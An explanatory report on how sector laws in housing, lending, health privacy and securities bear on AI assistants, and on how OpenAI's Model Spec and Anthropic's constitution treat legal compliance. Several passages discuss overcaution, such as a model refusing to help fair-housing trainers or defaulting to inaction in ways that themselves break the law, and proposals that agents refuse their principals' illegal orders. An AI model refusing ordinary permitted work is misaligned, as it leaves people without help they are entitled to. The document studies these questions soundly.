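# Making general-purpose AI assistants follow local housing, lending, health privacy and securities law

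## The four bodies of law and where an assistant meets them

A general-purpose AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language on almost any subject. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the models and sell access to them, and many other businesses build products with them. The same model might help a landlord in Cincinnati answer enquiries about vacant apartments, a bank guide people through a loan application, a clinic draft replies to patients, and a stockbroker explain a customer's holdings.

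Landlords, lenders, doctors and investment advisers work under different sector rules, which are legal duties that apply to one line of business. Congress passed the main American statutes in these four sectors between 1940 and 1996, and wrote them for these people and the firms that employ them. When an AI assistant takes over part of a letting agent's or a loan officer's work, someone has to decide whether to put the duty in the model, in the product that a business builds on it, or partly in each.

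### The parts of the product

The developer is the company that trains the underlying model. It first trains the model on an enormous body of text, then uses examples and feedback to shape how the model responds. Training produces a fixed set of numbers, the model's weights, which are normally the same for every customer. Some developers also publish a model specification, a statement of how their models should behave, which they use in training and evaluation. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution.

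The deployer is the business that offers a product built on the model, such as a landlord, bank, clinic or broker. (OpenAI's documents call these business customers "developers", which can confuse readers who move between sources.) Deployers rarely change the model's weights. They control the model most directly through the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that come before the conversation and that the user normally doesn't see. A landlord's system prompt might give the rents and the pet policy and tell the assistant to discuss nothing else. Developers also write system prompts for their own apps. The system prompt is part of the deployment layer, which is everything a deployer puts around the model: instructions, documents the software looks up, limits on the tools the model can use, checks on its output, human review and logs.

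Suppose a woman writes on a landlord's website that she has two children and asks whether the two-bedroom apartment is still available. The landlord's software combines her question with the system prompt and the current vacancy list and sends them to the developer's servers, where the model drafts a reply. The software may check the draft for forbidden phrases before showing her the reply and storing a copy. American housing law protects families with children, so a wrong answer could be illegal, and someone could prevent it at several points in this process. The landlord knows which apartments are vacant but must rely on the developer, who has never seen the lease, to change the model's weights.

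One company can also be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is when it offers ChatGPT to the public with no landlord, bank or clinic between it and the user.

### Housing

The US Fair Housing Act, which Congress passed in 1968 and widened in 1988, covers the sale, rental and financing of dwellings and other housing-related activities. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) administers it. A notice of 14 January 2026 (HUD, 2026) lists the seven protected characteristics, the traits on which the Act forbids discrimination: race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin. Familial status means, roughly, having children under 18 in the household or expecting one. States and cities add to the list. Ohio adds ancestry and military status, according to the State of Ohio's brochure *Know Your Rights*.

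The Act covers nearly everyone who sells, lets, brokers, finances or advertises homes, with a few exemptions for small owners. Its duties begin well before a lease is signed. The same Ohio brochure lists refusing to negotiate, setting different terms and falsely denying that a home is available as prohibited acts, and an assistant that handles enquiries could do any of these in its first reply.

Two of the Act's prohibitions bear directly on what an assistant writes. The first is steering, which means guiding home seekers toward or away from areas because of a protected characteristic. If a user tells a letting agency's assistant that her family is Muslim and asks where they would feel at home, she is inviting steering, perhaps unknowingly, and a list of districts sorted by religion could put the agency in breach. The second is the advertising rule, which forbids anyone to make or publish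 a notice or statement about a sale or rental that indicates a preference or limitation based on a protected characteristic. A landlord who asks for a listing that calls the apartment "ideal for a couple without children" is asking the assistant to write a statement that violates this rule. The advertising rule applies even to owners whom the Act exempts from its other rules, such as a person who lets rooms in the small building where she lives.

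Besides avoiding unequal treatment, landlords must make reasonable accommodations for disabled tenants, which can mean treating them differently. An AI assistant that applies a no-pets policy to every tenant, including one with an assistance dog, may well have broken the law. The *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights coalition, counted 20,805 housing discrimination complaints in 2025, more than 55 percent of which concerned disability. The count is incomplete because HUD declined to share its own figures and those of the state and local agencies it funds.

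Great Britain's counterpart is the Equality Act 2010, which forbids discrimination by those who let, sell or manage premises. It names sexual orientation and gender reassignment as protected characteristics, which the American list does not, but has no equivalent of familial status. The Renters' Rights Act 2025 fills part of that gap in England. Since 1 May 2026, it has barred landlords and agents from turning renters away for having children or receiving benefits. US federal housing law has no general protection for people on benefits. An assistant that learned its housing law from American text would therefore miss some of the people protected in England and assume protections that don't exist there.

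### Two kinds of discrimination

Lawyers in the United States distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. The leasing assistant would fit that definition if it quoted a larger deposit to enquirers who mention children, though a court would still have to decide whose motive counts when software gave the quote.

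Disparate impact is harm to a protected group from a neutral-looking practice that lacks sufficient justification. Suppose the landlord instructs the assistant to screen out anyone without a full-time job. The instruction mentions no protected characteristic and the assistant applies it to everybody, yet it will turn away disabled people who live on benefits and could pay the rent. HUD's regulation sets out a three-step test. The complainant must first show that the practice has, or predictably will have, a discriminatory effect. The landlord must then show that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial and legitimate interest. If the landlord succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same interest. A single conversation will not normally reveal a disparate impact, because the evidence is in the outcomes for hundreds of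 applicants.

The federal government is now abandoning disparate-impact liability, faster in lending than in housing. In January, HUD proposed to delete its disparate-impact regulation and leave the question to the courts. On 10 August it made a supplementary proposal to remove similar provisions from its rules for recipients of federal money (HUD, 2026). Neither proposal had become a final rule by early December 2026. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that repeal would not change the text of the Act or bar claims that courts recognise. *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule*, from NCSHA, the association of state housing agencies, recounts that the Supreme Court recognised such claims in its 2015 *Inclusive Communities* decision. HUD already gives priority to claims of intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to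 Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, so private plaintiffs and the states will probably bring more of the remaining cases.

HUD's August notice states the objection to disparate-impact liability most fully. HUD argues that a business liable for unequal outcomes it never intended has to investigate the race of the people it serves, and may then adjust its decisions to even out the numbers. The constitutional guarantee of equal protection forbids such racial balancing. HUD was writing about recipients of federal funds, but the reasoning extends to any landlord. *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026) describes disparate-impact liability as a long-standing and important tool against housing discrimination, and its defenders add that neutral criteria often conceal bias. The two sides disagree about whether an unjustified unequal outcome is a wrong in itself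 or only a possible clue to a bad motive. Software strengthens both arguments. A deployer cannot look for a disparate impact without recording or estimating who belongs to which group, which is what HUD objects to. But motive is harder to find in a model's weights than in a letting agent's emails, so outcomes are some of the best evidence available.

British law has a similar doctrine, indirect discrimination, which is more stable because Parliament wrote it into the Equality Act. A criterion that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the landlord can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

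### Lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) forbids creditors to discriminate on grounds of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects applicants whose income comes from public assistance and those who have exercised their rights under consumer credit law. It does not list disability or familial status, both of which are central to housing law. The Act covers business credit as well as consumer credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* page, these rules extend from the application and the standards of creditworthiness to servicing, collection and termination, so they cover even an assistant that only chases late payments.

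Unlike housing law, lending law requires a written notice of reasons when a creditor refuses credit. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the required contents: the action taken, the creditor's name and address, a statement of the applicant's rights under the Act, the name and address of the supervising agency, and either the specific reasons or notice of a right to request them within 60 days. The creditor must send the notice within 30 days after the application is complete. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that a refusal based on an incomplete application can require the same notice.

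A chatbot can trigger this duty by accident. The CFPB's official commentary gives the example of a creditor that tells a consumer it would not approve a mortgage because of a bankruptcy in the consumer's record. That creditor has denied an application for credit, even if the consumer thought of the exchange as an enquiry. A user might similarly tell a bank's assistant about a bankruptcy three years ago and ask about her chances of getting a mortgage. If the assistant explains how lenders generally treat bankruptcies, the bank probably hasn't denied an application. If the assistant evaluates what she disclosed and says the bank would turn her down, the exchange closely matches the commentary's example, and the bank may owe her a written notice without anyone on its staff knowing. If the bank owes the notice and doesn't send it within the 30 days, it is in breach even if the assistant's reply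 was accurate and unbiased.

The lending rules on disparate impact have already changed. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and stated that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants to focus on statements of an intent to discriminate, and restricted the credit programmes that lenders may aim at disadvantaged groups. It took effect on 21 July 2026, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress by the federal audit office. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the changes on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as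 the second such suit.

Different rules therefore apply to different loans from the same bank. Of the federal statutes described here, only ECOA covers a car loan, and the bureau's position is that only disparate treatment can violate ECOA. Both ECOA and the Fair Housing Act cover a mortgage, and courts still hear disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises creditors to keep analysing their policies for disparate impact, because liability survives in housing law and under many state statutes. State officials have signalled that they intend to use those statutes. On 17 September 2026, fourteen attorneys general issued guidance affirming that federal and state civil rights protections, including those in lending, remain enforceable. Smith (2026) welcomed the guidance in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination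 Protections*.

The nearest counterpart in the European Union is the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, whose rules member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 and leaves mortgages to a separate directive. A lender must tell the consumer of a refusal without undue delay and say whether the assessment involved automated processing. If it did, the consumer can get a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view and have a person review the decision. ECOA entitles a refused applicant to reasons but not to human review, so a bank that used the same assistant in Ohio and Munich would need staff in Munich to review decisions on request.

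### Health information

The relevant American law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), together with the privacy and security rules under it. HIPAA applies only to covered entities and their business associates, though people often take it for a general medical privacy law. Covered entities are health plans, clearinghouses that process billing data, and doctors, hospitals, laboratories and other providers that conduct standard transactions, such as insurance claims, electronically. Business associates are outside companies that handle identifiable patient information on a covered entity's behalf.

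A covered entity may use and disclose patient information for treatment, payment and its own operations, and for other purposes that the rules list. For most other uses it needs the patient's written authorisation. It must also protect the data, report breaches and give patients access to their records. If a clinic sends patient messages to a model on the developer's servers, the developer becomes a business associate, and the clinic must have a business associate agreement with it before sending any messages.

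The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, covers almost any organisation that processes personal data, not just those in listed professions. It puts health data in a special category that is unlawful to process unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. It also applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it. Most of the duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and fewer fall on a processor, which handles data on the controller's instructions.

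Suppose a woman in Columbus, Ohio, downloads her blood test results from her hospital's website, uploads them to a consumer chatbot and asks whether her kidneys are getting worse. HIPAA requires the hospital, as a covered entity, to protect its copy of the results. It does not apply to the copy she uploaded, because the company behind the chatbot is neither a provider nor an insurer and acts for her, not for the hospital. She still has some protection. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises, the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule may require the company to tell her about a leak, and state law may add more. But no federal health privacy rule limits the company to a fixed set of purposes the way HIPAA limits the hospital.

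A woman in Leipzig uploads the same kind of report to the same chatbot. The GDPR applies to the company as soon as the file arrives, wherever its servers are, because it offers the service to people in Germany. The company needs a legal basis for processing her data and, because this is health data, must also meet one of the special exceptions. For a consumer app, that exception will usually be explicit consent. The company must tell her what it will do with the report, give her a copy of her data on request, and erase the data if she withdraws her consent and no other ground for keeping it remains. She has no duties under the regulation, which exempts purely personal activity.

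If the woman in the Ohio case had instead uploaded her blood test to the hospital's own assistant on its website, running the same model, HIPAA would cover the hospital as a covered entity and the developer as its business associate. Her question, the file and the model's reply could all be identical to those in the consumer app. HIPAA and the GDPR mostly regulate what happens to the information rather than the quality of the medical answer, so in every version of the case the model could give an excellent answer about kidneys while the company providing it broke the law.

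### Securities

In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 requires investment advisers to register, the larger ones with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and most smaller ones with the states. Advisers also owe their clients a fiduciary duty, meaning they must put the client's interests before their own. Brokers register under a separate statute, and since June 2020 an SEC rule has required them to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. It is difficult to determine when an assistant's answers start to count as advice.

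The 1940 Act defines an adviser as any person who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others on the value of securities or on whether to buy or sell them, "either directly or through publications or writings". Alone, this definition would cover every financial columnist, so the Act excludes the publisher of a genuine newspaper, magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". The leading case on that exclusion is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lowe v. SEC* (1985).

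Christopher Lowe ran a registered advisory firm until 1981, when the SEC revoked its registration after he was convicted of offences that included misappropriating a client's funds. He went on publishing investment newsletters. The main one had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers, recommended particular stocks to buy, sell or hold, and advertised a telephone hotline. The SEC sued to stop him. The Court held that the newsletters fell within the exclusion. It read Congress as meaning to regulate people who provide "personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns", and held that commenting on specific securities does not by itself make advice personalised. Lowe's newsletters went to the public and took no account of any reader's portfolio. He did not have to register as long as his communications stayed "entirely impersonal". Three justices agreed with the result but read the exclusion more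 narrowly.

The trial court had forbidden Lowe to give subscribers information by telephone, by individual letter or in person, and by the time the case reached the Supreme Court he was no longer contesting the ban on a hotline for personalised advice. He could therefore print his opinions about stocks for 19,000 people but could not give a single caller advice fitted to that caller's circumstances.

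An assistant can cross that line within a minute. If a user asks what a bond fund is, or what has been happening to bank shares, the answer is close to Lowe's newsletter. If she then writes that she is 58, has $400,000 saved with two thirds of it in her employer's stock, and wants to know whether to sell, a reply that weighs those facts looks much more like the hotline. The exclusion for publishers also fits poorly with a product that writes each answer on demand for one reader and circulates nothing on a regular schedule. The U.S. Supreme Court found it significant that the SEC had not shown Lowe to have authority over subscribers' money, power to make decisions for them, or individual dealings with them about their investments. A general-purpose chatbot usually has no authority over anyone's money, which helps its developer, but it does deal with users individually. The developer of a free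 app could also dispute whether it gives advice "for compensation", though that argument gets weaker once users pay a subscription. Under *Lowe*, the right question about an assistant's reply is how far it is fitted to one person, but the case does not settle how a court would classify the company that supplies the assistant.

The United Kingdom draws a similar line in a different place. Anyone who advises on investments there by way of business needs authorisation or an exemption. For most authorised firms, regulated advice means a personal recommendation, which is one presented as suitable for the customer or based on her circumstances. For unauthorised businesses the definition is wider and can include untailored advice on the merits of a particular investment. Since 6 April 2026, authorised firms have also been able to offer an intermediate service called targeted support. They may suggest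 a course of action to a group of customers who share certain features, such as large cash holdings, without fully assessing each customer. A British broker's assistant can therefore have three settings where *Lowe* suggests two, although only firms with the right permission can use the targeted support setting.

### How the rules differ

The rules differ in whom they bind. HIPAA and ECOA apply to companies in particular roles. A company that is not a covered entity, a business associate or a creditor can handle medical or financial information without coming under either law. The advertising rule in housing, the Advisers Act and the GDPR apply to conduct, so they can cover anyone who publishes the listing, sells the advice or processes the data. For a developer with its own consumer app, role-based rules tend to apply through its business customers, while conduct-based rules may apply directly,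 though how courts apply them to AI companies is unsettled.

The four bodies of law also differ in what they forbid or require. A single sentence can break the advertising rule, and a person or a filter could catch it. Disparate impact appears only across many decisions. The notice rule requires someone to send a letter giving reasons after the decision, and the health privacy rules govern where a file goes and what a company later does with it. Training a model to choose its words well would help most with advertising, steering, and keeping general information apart from personal advice, but it could do very little about a missing business associate agreement.

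Finally, the laws differ by place, and the place that matters depends on the rule. In housing, it is mainly where the dwelling is, so a tenant writing from London about an apartment in Cincinnati is asking about Ohio law. Under the GDPR, it can be where the user is or where the company is established. European consumer credit law is implemented through 27 national statutes, and American states and cities add their own duties. The law also changes over time. The federal lending regulation included an effects test through 20 July 2026, and its removal the next day did not change the weights of models already in service.

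## What published model specifications say about obeying the law

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published how they want their models to treat the law. OpenAI's Model Spec has included an explicit rule about this since its first version in May 2024, and OpenAI has rewritten it at least twice. Anthropic's constitution relies less on rules and more on the model's judgment. A landlord or bank that builds on one of these models also takes on its developer's approach to the law, perhaps without having read the document.

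### From a single sentence to a chain of command

OpenAI's first Model Spec separated firm rules from defaults that customers could change. One of the firm rules was "Comply with applicable laws", which *Introducing the Model Spec* stated as a requirement that the model not "promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity". According to a note, legality can depend on the jurisdiction.

The sentence went further than most law does. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz objected that the law does not require this, at least in the United States. Fair housing trainers, for instance, can legally explain to new letting agents exactly how steering works. A model that interpreted "facilitate" strictly might refuse to help them prepare the course.

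On 12 February 2025, OpenAI (2025) reorganised its Model Spec around a chain of command. Every instruction now had an authority level, which determined who could override it. Platform-level rules came from OpenAI and bound everyone. Below them came the deployer's instructions, then the user's, and last the guidelines, which gave way even to hints in the conversation. For example, a user who asked for a realistic pirate implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. Rules had previously stood above and outside the chain, as Mowshowitz observed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, but were now part of it.

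Under this ranking, a landlord can limit the assistant to questions about vacancies, and the assistant should keep to that limit even if a tenant tells it not to. The landlord can't lift a platform-level rule. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, defends this ranking by arguing that a company would be adjudicating morality "at a very broad level" if it trained its models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society.

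The ranking matters to any deployer who plans to supply local law as a document. Quoted text, file attachments and search results have no authority by default. If the landlord's software retrieves Ohio's housing statute and places it beside an enquiry, the model should treat the statute as information, not as an instruction, unless the landlord's system prompt tells the model to follow it. Without that line, the model's compliance depends on whether it recognises the statute as applicable law.

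### Breaking the law without meaning to

The February 2025 law rule was narrower than its predecessor. The model must not "engage in illegal activity", including producing illegal content and taking illegal actions. The word "facilitate" moved to a separate platform-level rule, under which the model refuses when someone asks for help with illicit behaviour or reveals an illicit purpose.

This split works better for burglary than for housing. A landlord who asks for a listing that calls an apartment "ideal for a couple without children" probably thinks he is describing the apartment. He reveals no illicit purpose, and OpenAI tells the model to assume the best when intent is unclear and never to ask about intent to decide whether to refuse. The law rule is the only one left, and it applies only if the listing is itself illegal content. The model therefore has to know housing law to recognize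 the problem.

Under the same version, the model was supposed to default to inaction when two platform-level principles conflicted. In the four sectors, inaction can itself break the law, though it is a reasonable fallback for a request about explosives. A bank that refuses a loan and then does nothing violates the notice rule after 30 days, and a letting assistant that stops answering a family may have refused to negotiate with them.

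### Local law in the October 2025 version

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI renamed the platform level "root" and placed it above a separate system level, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Root rules come only from the Model Spec, and no message can override them. System-level rules also bind deployers and users, but OpenAI can change them for a particular product or group of users through a system message.

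In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) put the law rule at system level, although the overview of the same document describes root rules as the ones that stop models from violating laws. This placement lets OpenAI adjust how a model handles one country's law without retraining it, while a deployer in that country still can't switch the rule off. If a local law requires something that a root rule forbids, the root rule takes precedence. The default to inaction doesn't apply, because the law rule no longer has the same rank as the root rule.

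OpenAI expanded the rule itself, which now says the model should operate within legal constraints, "including applicable local law for local deployments of models", to the extent that this is consistent with OpenAI's red-line principles. These principles appear at the start of the document and include commitments that nobody should use the models for persecution or mass surveillance and that OpenAI will safeguard privacy. Where a local law conflicts with them, the model may still give safety-critical information, add context or refuse. OpenAI has thus reserved the right to disobey some laws of its own choosing.

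Another red-line principle covers products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Under it, localisation must never override any principle above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". Read alone, the exception would let a local law override even a root rule, which is hard to reconcile with the statement elsewhere that nothing overrides root rules. A narrower reading, in which local law can override everything except root rules, fits the rest of the document better, though the text doesn't state this explicitly.

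OpenAI also made two promises about disclosure. First, the company will be open about significant changes it makes to its consumer products because of local laws. Second, the model must flag legally required changes in every response they affect. If it leaves something out, it must name the type of information and the reason, and it must identify anything the law made it add. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the Model Spec's commitments go beyond model behaviour that anyone can measure directly. The first promise is one of these, because a regulator could not tell from the model's answers whether OpenAI had kept it.

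OpenAI seems to have had censorship laws in mind when it wrote the duty to flag omissions, but the duty applies equally to sector rules. Suppose a letting agency's assistant declines to sort districts by religion because the law forbids steering. If the agency's product counts as a local deployment, the assistant should also tell the user what kind of information it left out and why, so that she knows a fuller answer exists.

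### Fairness, professional advice and private data

Some of the Model Spec's other rules bear more directly on housing, lending, health privacy and securities than its rule on obeying the law does. One is "Uphold fairness", which was a platform-level rule in February 2025 and a root-level rule by October. It applies when the model helps someone make a decision, and it forbids the model to discriminate on the basis of demographic details or protected traits "unless legally or contextually required". In OpenAI's example, a user submits the same geometry proof twice for marking, once as Mike's and once as Maria's, and the model should give both the same score. This is a paired test, which compares how a system treats two cases that are identical except for one protected characteristic.

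A model that always passed such tests would avoid much disparate treatment. The exception for legal requirements is necessary because it allows reasonable accommodations. The exception for what is "contextually required" is looser. OpenAI's only example is an age restriction on a service, and a deployer could argue that many preferences are part of the context.

The rule is of little help with disparate impact. Under it, the model should apply the same standards across similar situations, and a landlord who turns away everyone without a full-time job meets that test even if the policy excludes some protected groups more than others. The rule also doesn't define protected traits. Marital status is protected under American lending law but not under the federal housing statute, so a model that uses one general list will be wrong about either lending or housing.

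The rule on professional advice ranks lower. On legal, medical and financial matters, the model should give information but not the definitive advice a licensed professional would give, and should add a short disclaimer or suggest seeing someone qualified. If a user asks whether to buy shares in a company called Acme, the model should say that it can't give direct financial advice, mention that broad index funds suit most people better, and offer to go over the arguments for and against buying the shares. OpenAI counts simply refusing to answer as a violation.

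That answer is close to what *Lowe* treats as impersonal advice, since it would be the same for any reader. But the model then offers to discuss what drew the user to Acme, and her reply could include the personal facts that make advice personal. Britain defines advice more widely for unauthorised businesses, so even the case for and against a named share needs careful wording there.

OpenAI makes the advice rule a developer-level default, which means that deployers can override it and users can't. Under the chain of command, a registered adviser can therefore tell the model to give full recommendations, but so can an unregistered business, because the authority level depends only on who gave the instruction, not on whether they hold a licence. OpenAI has to deal with unregistered businesses through its usage policies and customer contracts.

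The Model Spec's treatment of personal data has the same limit. A root rule forbids the model to supply private information about people, but the model may transform material that the user has provided, and should assume that the user has permission to provide it. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model extracts names and phone numbers from an alumni directory into a spreadsheet. If a receptionist uploads a clinic's patient list with the same request, the task looks identical. Whether it is legal under HIPAA depends partly on whether the clinic has a business associate agreement with the developer, and the conversation doesn't include that information. OpenAI leaves further precautions against misuse of this exception to measures outside the Model Spec, partly because "the model will often not have sufficient context" to judge.

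### Two roommate advertisements

Two examples in the February 2025 version are about housing. In each, a user asks for a classified ad for a roommate in Brooklyn, "someone fun and active". One request ends with "No white people" and the other with "No parents". OpenAI wanted the model to refuse the first request and to write the second ad with "No Parents" in the headline. It marked a refusal of the second request as a violation.

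By October 2025 OpenAI had changed the answer to the first request. In the new answer, the model drafts the ad without the racial exclusion and explains that it omitted it because it would be discriminatory. The change fits a general move that September from flat refusals to partial help. The "No parents" example, including its headline, did not change.

The federal advertising rule lists race and familial status together. The federal appeals court for New York judges an ad by what it would suggest to an ordinary reader, a test it set out in *Ragin v. New York Times* (1991). An ordinary reader would take "No parents" to exclude people who live with their children, even though a parent whose children have grown up and left has no protection. If the ad offered a separate apartment, it would almost certainly break the rule, and so would the other ad.

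The Fair Housing Act does not, however, cover the choice of a roommate, at least in the western United States. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held this in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommate.com* (2012). The case concerned a website that matched people looking for roommates. The site asked users about their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and about what they would accept in a roommate. The court read "dwelling" to mean a self-contained home and not a room inside one, partly to avoid a constitutional problem. Roommates share a kitchen and a bathroom and depend on each other for their safety, so a law that controlled the choice would intrude on privacy and on the freedom to form close relationships.

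On that reading, neither ad breaks the federal rule. But Brooklyn is outside the Ninth Circuit, so courts in New York don't have to follow the decision. New York City's human rights law forbids landlords to discriminate because children would live in the home, and it also bans discriminatory ads. It exempts people who rent out a room in the home they occupy, unless the housing is publicly assisted. The exemption appears to cover the ad too, and it doesn't distinguish between excluding parents and excluding a race.

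The Civil Rights Act of 1866 forbids racial discrimination in renting property and has no exemption for roommates. It does not mention families or advertising. Choosing a roommate by race therefore carries a legal risk that turning away parents does not, though the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about privacy might also limit the 1866 Act.

Housing law thus only weakly supports treating the two ads so differently. OpenAI's distinction comes from two other rules. The first ad illustrates the rule against hateful content, which names race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability as examples of protected groups. The second illustrates a much weaker rule against gratuitous abuse, where it follows a request to make fun of a short, balding professor. OpenAI doesn't apply its rule on obeying the law in either example.

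"No parents" is defensible as legal advice to a Brooklyn tenant who wants a roommate, but it is a risky training example. A model that learns to write it in a roommate ad may also write it for a landlord letting a whole apartment, and the two requests can differ by one word. The model could tell them apart by asking whether the advertiser will live there too.

### The rewrite of October 2026

OpenAI updated the Model Spec again in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly to revise its guidance on how models should treat teenagers, and then reorganised it on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The guidance now follows five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent.

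The update seems to have changed the legal framework less than the layout. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the red-line principles unchanged, so the exception for legal compliance and the company's promise to disclose local changes are still in force. The chain of command is also essentially the same. OpenAI did change its description of the purpose of root rules, which now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private information and violations of applicable laws. Mowshowitz thinks the new description is worse because it puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm. For landlords and banks, it makes the law look more central. The wording given above for the law, fairness and advice rules, and for the Brooklyn ads, dates from October 2025, and a deployer should compare it with the new text before relying on it.

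A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec could affect which law a model applies. It covers how models should use memories, earlier conversations and context from tools (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). If a user mentioned months ago that she lives in Leipzig, that is a useful clue about her data protection rights, but it would mislead the model if she is now asking about an apartment in Cincinnati. Mowshowitz reports that the new guidance warns models not to overgeneralise from what they know about a user.

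OpenAI still cautions that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", a sentence Cornelißen quotes near the top of his article. Every rule described here is a goal OpenAI has for its models.

### Anthropic's constitution

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution, and thinks the October rewrite widened the gap. In the constitution, published in January 2026 for its Claude models, Anthropic explains its reasons at length and generally prefers judgment to rules. The document also lists a few things the model must never do, such as help build weapons capable of causing mass casualties, but none of them concerns housing, lending, medical privacy or securities.

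Anthropic calls deployers "operators" and asks the model to treat them roughly as an employee treats a reasonably trusted employer, following even odd instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them. Operators may restrict what the model does for users, but they may not direct it to work against those users. Anthropic says the model should refuse to facilitate clearly illegal acts against users, even if an operator instructs it to, such as unauthorised data collection, illegal discrimination based on protected characteristics and violations of consumer protection law.

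When the woman with two children writes to a landlord's assistant, the system prompt might tell the model to quote families a larger deposit. The constitution gives the model a direct reason to refuse, and it mentions the relevant kind of law. OpenAI's fairness rule would probably lead it to refuse too, but the rule doesn't mention legality. Both documents are harder to apply to the instruction to screen out everyone without a full-time job. Whether that instruction is illegal depends on the landlord's justification and on how courts treat disparate impact, so few lawyers would call it clearly illegal from the instruction alone.

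The floor also protects only users. When a landlord is the user and asks for a listing that excludes children, the families who might have answered it are third parties. The model must then weigh their interests among many others, and respect for the law is only one of several values that Anthropic lists for it to consider. The constitution also suggests that the model ask what a conscientious professional would do in its position, and it includes attention to relevant laws in good professional conduct. This is a promising way to get the model to follow sector rules, since a conscientious letting agent knows the local advertising rule. But she knows it because she works in one city and took a course on it, while the model must first work out which city's rules apply.

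The two companies lean in opposite directions on advice. By default, OpenAI wants its model to avoid giving definitive professional advice, but a deployer can change this. Anthropic hopes its model will give frank advice that fits the person's situation and isn't watered down out of defensive caution. Many users will find that more helpful, including people who can't afford a financial adviser, but it also brings the model closer to what *Lowe* treats as personal advice. A broker may therefore have to add restrictions if it builds on Anthropic's model, or relax the default if it builds on OpenAI's.

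### Finding the applicable law

Neither the Model Spec, in its versions up to October 2025, nor Anthropic's constitution sets out the rules for housing, lending, health privacy or securities. The rules have to come from the model's training or from the deployer. This is understandable, because both documents are meant to cover every subject and country, and a list of fair housing rules would have needed several amendments in 2026 alone.

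The lack of a method for working out which law applies is more serious. OpenAI's law rule lists the jurisdictions of the deployer and the user as examples of what can matter, but doesn't mention the location of the dwelling. If the London tenant asked a Delaware company about the Cincinnati apartment, a model that considered only those two jurisdictions would not consider Ohio law. The words "such as" allow for other factors, but OpenAI doesn't rank them or explain how the model should identify them. OpenAI also warns that a model in a deployer's product can't tell whether there is a separate end user, let alone where she is.

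In one example from OpenAI's model specification, a user types "legal insider trading", and the approved answer explains that corporate insiders may trade shares in their own companies if they follow the rules of "the country's securities regulator". The answer is correct everywhere because it doesn't name a country. That is enough for a curious user, but a company director who wants to sell shares needs to know which country's rules apply and what they require.

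Changes over time cause a similar problem. Under the February 2025 version, the model was to follow the edition of the Model Spec on which OpenAI had trained it and ignore later ones unless a platform-level instruction required otherwise. This keeps behaviour stable until OpenAI puts a new edition into effect, but the law changes on dates that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic controls. The instruction to comply with applicable laws would not by itself give an older model the information that Regulation B no longer includes an effects test.

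Under OpenAI's rule on obeying the law, the bank that uses one assistant in Ohio and Munich has no authority to order the model to ignore the law of either place. But someone still has to tell the assistant that the Munich customer has a right to human review.

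## The case for building legal duties into the model

A developer could train the assistant to know about the Munich customer's right to human review, so that no bank would have to remember to mention it. The fullest argument for doing so comes from legal scholars who were concerned with much more serious harms than a missed review. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when the people they work for order them. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer, such as sending emails or moving files, as well as answering questions. The article helped start a small field, which Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) summarise what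 more than forty scholars thought of the idea when they met in Cambridge in August 2025.

### Agents that act for careless employers

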